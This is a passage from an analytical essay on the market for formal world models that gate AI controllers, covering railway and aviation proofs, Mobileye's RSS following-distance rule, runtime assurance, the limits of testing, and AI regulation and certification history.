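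Some customers do pay for formal verification. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes five years of work by Galois verifying cryptographic software for demanding industrial users. One project covered LibCrypto, the cryptographic library of Amazon's cloud business, whose code experts had audited for years before Galois began. The proof came with 30 or 40 written caveats. Galois first proved the result for certain fixed key sizes, and extending it to every size took nearly as much work again, although the two versions looked almost the same. Such effort is hard to predict. Galois also warns that caveats disappear as a result passes from the client's engineers to its managers and then to its publicity department, which may announce that the system has no bugs. A formal world model would face the same risk, since its premises are caveats. A manager who remembers that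 the tank controller is verified, but forgets that the proof assumes demand of at most 3, may connect a new housing estate to the tank.

Price only partly explains why formal methods are not used more, as *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* also holds. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most systems have no coherent specification to verify them against. A client asked for one may send two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When the system does not match the document, the client may say that the difference does not matter, or that the team changed its mind six months ago.

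Galois spent several years trying to write a formal specification of the PDF document format, with help from the body that maintains the official standard. The task was harder than it should have been because users blame the reader program when a document fails to open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty documents, each slightly differently. Most documents in the large collection Galois studied were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Its specification did not match what real readers do or settle what they ought to do.

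Making proofs easier to produce would not help with this. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports rapid progress in "vericoding", where an AI system writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On a related task, automatic verification, the rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In an earlier post, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted that a job that took a software team a year might soon take an AI tool an afternoon. In both cases, somebody has already written the specification. Galois expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and operating-system kernel and then get stuck.

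Physical systems might be easier to specify than PDF. Galois finds that good specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about, with a clear boundary around the system, broad agreement on what it should do, and little change over time. The tank meets all of these conditions. The change in its water level is determined by inflow minus outflow, and software companies can't interpret that rule differently. A city's water network meets fewer of the conditions, because its managers may disagree about which district should lose pressure first in a drought.

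These accounts come from a few sellers, not a survey of buyers, and concern software rather than models of the world. They support the premise that a formal model without gated AI is usually worth less than it costs. They do not show that gated AI would make no difference, because the clients were deciding what to buy without it, and the missing-user argument also implies that such clients would refuse. The lack of specifications is better evidence for the sceptics, because gating an AI requires a specification as much as any other use does.

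### How much testing can show

Testing is not good enough for some targets, because nobody could ever run enough tests. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent, so that a system with failure rate p would be unlikely to pass by luck. So n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, this is about 3/p, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

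| Target | Testing without a failure | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs | About 8 hours at 10 seconds a run |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for about 12.5 years |
| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 copies running for about 340 years |

The driving figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which took the American death rate for human drivers as the standard and concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars meet it. The last row uses the target that Butler and Finelli (1993) examined in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A single failure during the test raises the total number of trials needed to about 4.7/p. If the developers change the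 software to fix the fault, the earlier trials were of a different program.

The first row shows why so many of Galois' clients are content without a proof. A firm that can tolerate one failure in a thousand runs can test for it overnight, and would be foolish to pay for a proof. Demand for proofs begins when failures must be so rare that testing for them would take years.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use, which won't be true when an attacker chooses the inputs. If one input in a billion opens a lock, random testing will probably miss it, but an intelligent attacker may find it and then use it every time. This is the best part of Omohundro's answer to Hatfield-Dodds. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that more capable AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. If he is right, bugs that firms sensibly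 budgeted for as rare will be triggered often.

### Validation and the same limit

The proof for the tank needs no trials, but the guarantee about the real tank also depends on ε, the chance in each step that the model is wrong. Suppose the water company has records of 10,000 steps in which demand never exceeded 3. By the 3/p rule, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that ε is below 0.0003. The guarantee for the next thousand steps is (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The company could have claimed the same 74 per cent without a model if it had run the AI controller for 10,000 steps without a failure. It would need three billion steps of demand records to show that ε is below one in a billion.

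Butler and Finelli found a similar difficulty in another shortcut, in which engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and comparing the results. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in ten billion hours. But programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard and make mistakes in the same places. To confirm that the failures are that independent, a tester would need billions of hours of observation, which the method was meant to avoid.

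The proof still has advantages over a test. The company would have to test each new controller from the beginning, but it can reuse its old demand records for every new version of the AI, as long as the AI does not affect demand (by setting the price of water, for instance). The company may also be able to support the premise without counting anything. If the outlet is too narrow to pass more than 3 units, then the evidence for the limit is a measurement of the pipe and what engineers know about how water flows through pipes. A proof based on such evidence can establish lower failure rates than any test could. To defeat it, an attacker has to drill a hole in the tank or tamper with the sensor, and a guard or a second sensor may be enough to stop that.

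A power company that wanted a similar proof about its grid would have no physical limit to measure for much of the demand, which depends on what millions of people do in a heatwave. It could make its model sound by installing equipment that cuts off customers when the load passes a set limit, but part of the burden would then fall on the customers who lose power.

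## Safety-critical engineering as the first user

Some systems must fail so rarely that nobody could test them for long enough to confirm the failure rate. The engineers who build them already pay for mathematical models of trains, aircraft and cars. If those models are worth their cost without gated AI, premise 1 of the missing-user argument is false in those industries, and an AI developer who wanted a gate could start from a model that somebody else had paid for.

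### Driverless metros

RATP, the public operator of the Paris metro, became a customer for proofs after safety concerns about its own software. Work began in 1977 on SACEM, the first computerised train protection system on the RER A commuter line, which ran to more than 60,000 lines of code. According to *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), people began to worry about this code before the system entered service. Engineers working with the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial reconstructed it as a mathematical specification and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which they corrected before service began in 1989. The opening was delayed by a year, according to slides from Atelier B (2001).

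RATP wanted its next system proved correct while programmers were writing it. Abrial had developed the B method for this, but the only tool for it was a prototype. RATP, together with the French national railway and the transport research institute INRETS, put €3 million into the tool over five years, according to Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021). RATP then chose B for line 14, its first driverless metro line, which opened in October 1998.

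In B, an engineer first writes an abstract description of what the software must do, then refines it step by step into code. Each step generates proof obligations, which are small theorems stating that the new version still does what the previous one specified. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes B models of railway software. The trackside software keeps two trains off the same section of track. The onboard software works out where the train is, calculates a braking curve from the slopes ahead, and triggers the emergency brake if the train is going too fast. For line 14, engineers wrote 110,000 lines of B and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada code. The paper reports that nobody has found a bug in the software since the proof was finished, in testing or in service. Lecomte and his colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind the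 B tool, so this is a seller's claim, although the line has been in service for a long time.

A typical on-board program generates 23,000 proof obligations. Software proves 83 per cent of them automatically, and a person has to guide the proofs of the other 3,900 or so. One larger controller generated 160,000 obligations. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) says that proof accounts for a substantial part of the development cost of such projects.

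These proofs concern software, but they rely on assumptions about the physical track, slopes and brakes. When Siemens installed a proved system on the San Juan metro, its engineers still had to check separately that the real network had the layout the proof assumed, as Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues report in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. People used to do this by hand, comparing 100,000 items of data with 1,000 rules on a typical line. It took more than six months, and the data kept changing. In 2003, ClearSy began writing the rules in B's mathematical language. Once the rules are written, a computer checks the data in minutes.

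ClearSy has also modelled whole signalling systems, including their operating procedures and computers. Its engineers wrote separate models, each one or two pages long. They had considered a single model of the whole system but expected it to be long and complicated and still to lack the details that determine whether the system is safe, such as how a train measures the distance it has travelled. They used the short models on New York's line 7 in 2012, and a second New York project in 2014 took half the effort because they could reuse them.

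Reuse also makes B profitable for manufacturers. Alstom has installed one B-based product on more than 100 metro lines, a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. Leuschel notes in *Programming in B* (2024) that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a cost-benefit study in a European rail project that projected benefits of about five times the cost of using formal methods. That figure is a forecast, but the repeat sales have already happened, so s exceeds K here and premise 1 is false.

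According to *Software is infrastructure*, successes like these are why the European standard for railway software, EN 50128, came to recommend formal methods. The recommendation was strongest for functions at the two highest safety integrity levels, where a failure could do the most harm. EN 50716 replaced the standard in 2023. In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows a manufacturer to use proofs in place of some tests. Lecomte and colleagues observe that several industries' standards now allow formal methods, but few firms outside the railways have adopted them. A manufacturer that may submit either a proof or a test result will usually choose whichever its engineers already know how to produce.

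### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a last-resort system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor called ACAS X. Its core is a table that scores every possible instruction for each combination of distance, altitude and speeds, and the system normally gives the pilot the instruction with the highest score. The designers computed the scores by optimisation, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for bothering the pilot. Nobody can judge by reading such a table whether it is safe, so verifying it resembles verifying a neural network.

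In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) modelled the two aircraft instead of the table. Their hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden events, such as a new instruction. They define a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. They also assume that the pilot obeys within a set delay and changes vertical speed at a minimum rate, usually a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, or faster.

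Suppose the system tells a pilot to climb. If the aircraft's vertical speed is v and the pilot reacts at once with the minimum upward acceleration a, the aircraft has risen v·t + a·t²/2 after t seconds. Once it reaches the required climb rate, it continues in a straight line. Any pilot who obeys flies on or above this path, so the instruction is safe if the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. The researchers derived such conditions for every type of instruction and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that instructions meeting them never lead to a near collision in the model.

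They then compared the conditions with the table's preferred instruction in each of its 648 billion states, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. In one state, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another is 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. If the first pilot does nothing, her aircraft rises 660 feet while the other drops 500, and they pass 560 feet apart. The table's instruction is not to climb. If she follows it and levels off at the assumed rate, she gains only about 68 feet more, and they pass about 32 feet apart.

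The FAA's designers had already found this fault by simulation. The proof also let the researchers check the table in billions of states that nobody had thought to test.

It also produced many false alarms. The first version of the conditions required an instruction to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. In about 15 billion of about 196 billion states, the table's instruction failed this test although another instruction would have passed. Many of these cases were harmless because ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. The researchers therefore wrote a more complicated model that allowed for a second instruction. The count fell to between 32 million and 899 million out of 648 billion, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. They built test encounters from these cases and sent them to the designers.

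Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a test of the table and not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the states they checked and its sensors are imperfect. The assumption of straight flight is also doubtful, since the other pilot may swerve. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can make the worst possible moves. They proved that the first aircraft can still escape under certain conditions, including that the other cannot outmanoeuvre it.

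The FAA was developing the system at public expense, and the proofs came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and elsewhere. The users were the FAA's designers, who needed to know where the table gave bad advice before pilots had to rely on it. This shows that a formal model of flight is useful without gated AI, but the metro is stronger evidence that a company would buy one.

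### A safe distance between cars

Mobileye, an Intel company that develops self-driving technology, built its own model because testing would have cost too much. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. They calculated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it had met this target. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns a few rules of careful driving into mathematics, starting with the rule not to hit the car in front.

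The rule requires the car behind to keep at least this distance:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be speeding up at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max.

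Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During its response time the rear car covers 15 + 0.375 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second. It then needs 31.5²/8, or about 124.0 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16, or 56.25 metres. The safe distance is 15 + 0.375 + 124.0 − 56.25, or about 83.2 metres.

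Two cars must come too close before they can collide, so RSS requires the rear car to respond as soon as the distance between them falls below d. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front car in the meantime. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

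An engineer can use the rule as a gate between a learned planner and the pedals. The gate continuously measures the distance to the car in front and calculates d. At 100 metres, the rule allows any acceleration the planner proposes. At 80 metres, the gate starts the response, and after half a second it rejects anything gentler than braking at 4 m/s². If several cars are nearby, it calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. Mobileye designed RSS with learned planners in mind, since the same paper describes how a car could use reinforcement learning to choose between manoeuvres such as following and overtaking.

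The original paper gave RSS as equations and definitions, which is not quite a formal model that a machine can check. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody could reason logically about the RSS rules in that form. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) fills part of this gap by modelling RSS in KeYmaera X and proving that cars do not collide if they follow the RSS rules for driving along a lane. It also turns the model into Python code, with monitors that check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

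The proof assumes that the driver in front will not brake harder than b_max and, in this simple version, will not reverse. The rear car has no way of knowing how good the other car's brakes are. The choice of numbers matters a great deal:

| Assumption | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 83.2 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 94.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 139.4 m |
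| The rear car can only be sure of braking at 3 m/s² | 124.5 m |
| The rear car can be sure of braking at 6 m/s² | 41.8 m |

If the gate assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the car brakes at 10, a car following at 83.2 metres may hit it. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would require a gap so long that other drivers would keep pulling into it. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding how much drivers may expect of one another.

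RSS also guarantees less than passengers might want. A car with traffic on every side cannot prevent another driver from swerving into it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident, and it bases its definition of "cause" on an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Meeting this requirement keeps the car from being to blame for a crash, but gives little indication of how many crashes will happen on a road where people drive unreasonably.

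Sensing is a separate weakness, because the gate fails if the car does not detect the truck in front. The Mobileye paper estimates that around 100,000 hours of recorded data, instead of a billion, would be enough to validate sensing if at least two independent subsystems detect each object. Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs applies here too, because fog may blind both subsystems at once.

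### Runtime assurance

The following-distance rule does not override the planner until the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an unverified controller and switches to a verified backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three components: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that keeps the system stable and safe, and a decision module. The module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's action might be unsafe, and switches back when the system is safe and stable again. In a car with an RSS gate, the learned planner is the high-performance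 controller, hard braking is the backup, and the distance check is the decision module.

Relying on a backup matters to the missing-user argument because it reduces the modelling work. The engineer only has to work out where the backup is reliable. But a weak backup tightly restricts what the learned controller can do. In the table above, a car with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² may follow at half the distance of one with a guarantee of only 4 m/s².

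Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem on mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They gave a high-performance controller, which had learned by imitating examples, several possible backups instead of one. While the robot runs, the system works out the region in which each backup is safe under current conditions and chooses between them, so that the learned controller can keep control for longer. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

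*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from steering to perception, where a learned component and a safety component cooperate. *GURU* (2026) applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents that do engineering work. The agents propose, a rules engine decides, and validated tools, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft, serve as the verified backup. The paper also cites earlier uses in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance because realistic systems with learned parts still cannot be completely verified.

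This work shows that engineers want gates for learned controllers. But most of it is research, and in a robotics experiment the same team usually builds the controller, the backup and the model. That team has no coordination problem to solve, and its experiment doesn't show that anyone would buy a model from somebody else.

### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Airworthiness authorities could create demand by accepting a gate as evidence. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is still writing its AI rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance on machine learning.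 The second issue, from 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight, but not those that operate with little or no human involvement.

In a summary for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a learned system performs its function safely within a declared set of operating conditions. The developer has to show where the training data came from and that they are representative, test the model on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs, and monitor it in service. According to *GURU*, FAA guidance from 2024 and an industry standard now in preparation take a similar approach and add learned components to a development process with independent verification. A developer can meet these requirements with data, tests and monitoring, without a formal world model.

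One passage in EASA's summary, on AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work, is more promising for gates. A tool needs qualification, the process by which a regulator accepts that people can rely on it, if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies that output. For example, if an airline uses AI to draw up maintenance schedules, a verifier that checked every schedule against a formal model of the maintenance rules might spare the developer from qualifying the AI and requalifying it after each update. That saving would be part of the gate's value. Its size depends on what EASA will count as full verification, and the passage does not cover AI that flies the aircraft.

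### Certification or gating

An AI developer can borrow one of these models only if it covers what the AI system will do, the developer can get access to it, and its owner has some reason to cooperate.

The proofs cover only part of the metro's software, much as they would cover only the gate in a gated AI system. Bonvoisin's diagram of line 14 separates the safety-critical software, which sets limits on speed and movement, from the functions that drive the train within them. Lecomte and his co-authors say that a typical on-board project has about as much handwritten, non-critical code as proved code. A company could in principle replace the driving software with a learned controller and keep the existing protection as its gate. It would gain little, because the trains already drive themselves and a learned controller might at best offer a smoother ride or a lower electricity bill. The model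 and the gate already exist here, so the missing user is the AI.

The simplest form of the ACAS X model would make a poor gate because it would overrule the table in billions of states where the designers had deliberately delayed an alert. Even the improved model found no provably safe instruction in roughly 2 per cent of the states, so a gate would need some other rule for those. The designers could tolerate these defects because they were using the model to look for faults, whereas a gate has to make a decision every time.

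Access is harder. Suppliers of train control keep their designs secret, even from their customers. RATP worked with several suppliers on a common specification so that their equipment would be interchangeable, and found that some of the safety constraints had no written justification because of industrial secrecy. It decided to reconstruct the reasoning in a formal model. In aviation, *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) says that realistic, non-proprietary studies are hard to find. The ACAS X proofs and RSS are public, but university researchers published the proofs, and Mobileye wanted the whole industry to adopt RSS. An owner that makes money from its model will probably charge for it or keep it private.

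A formal model can remain useful when a system's design changes. Track and brakes last for decades, so a model of them can be reused across many versions of the software that drives the train. Jeannin and colleagues used symbols instead of fixed numbers for quantities such as the pilot's delay, so that others could apply their proofs to later versions of ACAS X. But reuse depends on the next system being similar. ClearSy halved its effort on a second New York project, but that doesn't suggest the work would help with a power station.

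The skills these models require also limit how far they spread. RATP tried B for route interlocking, the logic that sets signals and points, and concluded that B was too different from the way signalling engineers work. It instead adopted a tool that checks the engineers' own diagrams. ClearSy and the chip maker STMicroelectronics used a version of B to design a circuit that passed its product tests, but the method did not catch on, partly because it took up the time of ClearSy's best people.

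In the experience of Lecomte and his co-authors, industry uses formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some process about ten times faster. RATP's own list of projects gives a safety case as the purpose of nearly every proof, and safety assessment as the purpose of the rest. The FAA's designers wanted to find faults before release. Of the three owners, only Mobileye set out to constrain a planner that might be learned, and it was building both the planner and the gate. Its case is better support for the idea that a single firm will pay for both parts than for the hope that one industry's models will serve another's AI.

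RATP may still be the most likely buyer of a larger model. Bonvoisin calls a complete formal demonstration of a system's safety "our Holy Grail", and RATP plans to build this demonstration in layers. It would use one set of models to derive requirements for each subsystem from the hazards on the line, and its own proof tool to check the code and data against those requirements. That tool already takes a formal model of the surrounding system as input and produces a proof certificate. RATP wants to judge its suppliers' safety claims for itself, so it has a reason to keep the model up to date whether or not an AI ever drives one of its trains.

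## Regulation as a source of demand

A legislature could create users for formal world models. If the law barred ungated AI from some uses, or penalised firms that ran it, those firms would need a verifier and a world model, and others could earn money by supplying them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the market for medicines. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards, so the industry invests heavily in clinical trials. Tegmark and Omohundro expect similar rules to make AI firms invest in safety. They propose enforcing the rules automatically, by requiring the makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code that carries a proof of compliance.

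The comparison overlooks that medical researchers had been running controlled trials for more than a decade when Congress began to require evidence from such trials in 1962. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to write the proof that a general-purpose AI would have to provide to this hardware.

### From a duty to a purchase

After a law passes, several people make decisions before anyone sells a model. Suppose a statute requires firms that use AI to control a water supply to keep the risk acceptably low. A committee of engineers then writes a technical standard that explains how. An assessor, who may work for the regulator or an independent firm, decides which evidence satisfies the standard. The water company buys the cheapest evidence the assessor will accept.

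The assessor's decision can matter more than the statute's wording. Suppose an AI saves the company £2 million a year after accident costs, and a gate would reduce those costs by £100,000 a year.

| Rule | Most the company would pay for the gate and its model |
|---|---|
| No rule | £100,000 a year |
| Ungated AI is illegal | £2.1 million a year |
| Ungated AI is legal if it passes a test programme costing £300,000 a year | £400,000 a year |

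A ban makes the gate the company's only way to keep the AI, so the company would pay up to the AI's whole benefit, £2.1 million a year, for the gate and model. If they cost more, it would give up the AI. If the assessor also accepts tests, the company can keep the AI without the gate and still be £1.7 million a year better off, so the gate is worth only £400,000 a year to it.

### How a proof enters a safety case

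An assessor often works from a safety case. To argue that the AI will keep the water tank from overflowing or running short, the company would divide its argument into smaller claims:

- every inflow the gate accepts keeps the level between 0 and 10, provided demand stays between 1 and 3;
- demand does stay between 1 and 3;
- the level sensor is accurate, and nothing can open the valve without the gate's approval.

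The proof establishes the first claim. Demand records or a narrow outlet would support the second, and inspections and hardware tests would support the third. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances that each claim is false, even if the causes are related. If the second and third claims each have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, the total for a proved gate is at most 2 in 1,000. A company that had only tested its controller, and could claim no better than 1 in 100 for the first claim, would have a total of 12 in 1,000. But if the sensor fails one year in ten, the total is about 10 per cent with the proof and 11 per cent without it, so the company should buy a better sensor.

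A proof also saves the assessor work. An auditor of the tank could check the first claim in seconds and spend her time on the other two. This is one reason the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report on US military software, calls formal methods the "gold standard" for high-assurance software.

Regulators must also choose between prescribing a method and requiring evidence about the finished product. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety standards, says that nobody has reliably shown that a prescribed development process leads to better software, since the result also depends on how well people carry out the process. A developer could satisfy a rule requiring formal methods with a flawless proof of an unimportant property.

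A rule about the product needs a threshold. In a 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked researchers how to make "societal risk curves" for AI. Nuclear and aviation regulators use these charts, which set the highest acceptable frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people. In 2001, for instance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed to treat an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. A safety specification could include that limit directly.

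### What AI laws now require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 9 requires a provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. A gated AI would fit these articles well, since its specification can contain the threshold and its fallback is a fail-safe plan. But a provider can also comply with ordinary tests and documents.

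The details will be in harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the duties the standard covers. A clause in one of these standards that gave credit for proofs could therefore create more demand than anything in the Act.

Regulation might not create demand for world models. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. With such methods, an engineer can sometimes prove that a network will still recognise a particular picture of a stop sign if every pixel changes by up to 1 per cent. The proof requires a verifier and a description of the network, but no model of the road.

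The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

American state AI laws focus on the developers of the largest models. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws and parts of the EU Act generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to also require an annual independent audit.

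Starting in January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, using "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act's requirements for the framework and the audit do not mention formal proof. The Act defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the Act sets no maximum probability, so a verifier would have no limit to check a probability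 bound against.

The penalties are also too small to justify the cost of a model. They run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest developer the audit covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The two builders in the earlier example had to spend £70 million on a model and a gate, so even if Illinois required both, a developer that considered only the fines would pay them instead.

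Vehicle rules come closer. UN Regulation 157 governs cars that keep their own lane on motorways. When another vehicle cuts in front, the car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible beforehand and the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay and then braking at 6 m/s². If the car is 10 metres per second faster than the other vehicle, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Regulators have already written part of a safety specification into law. They check it with track tests and an audit of the manufacturer's documents, and their newer rules for automated driving require a safety case. A manufacturer could include a proof in that safety case, but none of these laws requires one or specifies how much other evidence it would replace.

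### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The United States government once tried to create a market for proofs of computer security. In the 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share a computer without secrets leaking between them. A 1972 report for the Air Force estimated that not having such computers cost $100 million a year.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department, which had paid contractors to build secure systems, decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them instead. The criteria came out in 1983 and were nicknamed the Orange Book for the colour of their cover. Officials expected manufacturers to start in the lower classes and move up as the market grew. The top class, A1, required a formal model of the security policy and a proof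 that the system's design conformed to it. A planned higher class would have extended the proof to the code, but the final version omitted it.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can read their files; C2 adds a log of what they do | 33 |
| B1 | The system enforces labels such as "secret" | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | A formal security model and a more rigorous design | 11 |
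| A1 | A proof that the design conforms to the model | 4 |

Several of the 76 evaluations were repeats for new versions of the same product. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When the company considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3. Digital Equipment spent most of the 1980s developing a system meant to reach A1 and cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Lipner, the manager responsible for that decision, knows the market first-hand but also has a reason to defend the cancellation.

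Low sales and slow evaluation made each other worse. An evaluation could take years, by which time the product was expensive and out of date. Buyers chose newer, less secure machines, and low sales of the secure ones raised their price. Some government buyers required strong security in their tenders and then waived the requirement.

The specification was also a poor fit for the work. In one naval experiment with military messages, a system built on the standard security model was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the security guarantee. *What to Do?*, a 1997 conference slide, says that the Orange Book implemented an inappropriate security model. It calls for a new model and products that implement it, and adds that "we need customers who will buy it".

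The Orange Book is weaker evidence against mandates than it seems, because no general rule required agencies to buy A1 systems. In 1987 the government did require agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations rose from two or three a year in the 1980s to 17 in 1994, mostly in classes C2 and B1. The mandate worked for C2, which manufacturers could already nearly reach. Lipner nevertheless thinks the programme did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how manufacturers built their products.

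The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book around 1999. The top two of their seven assurance levels require a manufacturer to supply a formal model of the security policy. The highest level, EAL7, also requires a formal presentation of the design. Few products have reached it, and some of those are very simple, such as data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Makers of security chips for bank cards and passports have certified many products at EAL6. They sell large numbers of small, similar devices, so they can spread the cost of one formal model over many sales.

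The detailed evaluations of larger products lost support. Lipner reports that vulnerability researchers found evaluated products no more resistant to attack than others. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify its cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features. Very few of the discredited evaluations had involved a proof, so their failure is weak evidence about how well proved systems resist attack. It does show that a government can create demand for certificates without making products much more secure.

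### Britain's mandate for formal methods

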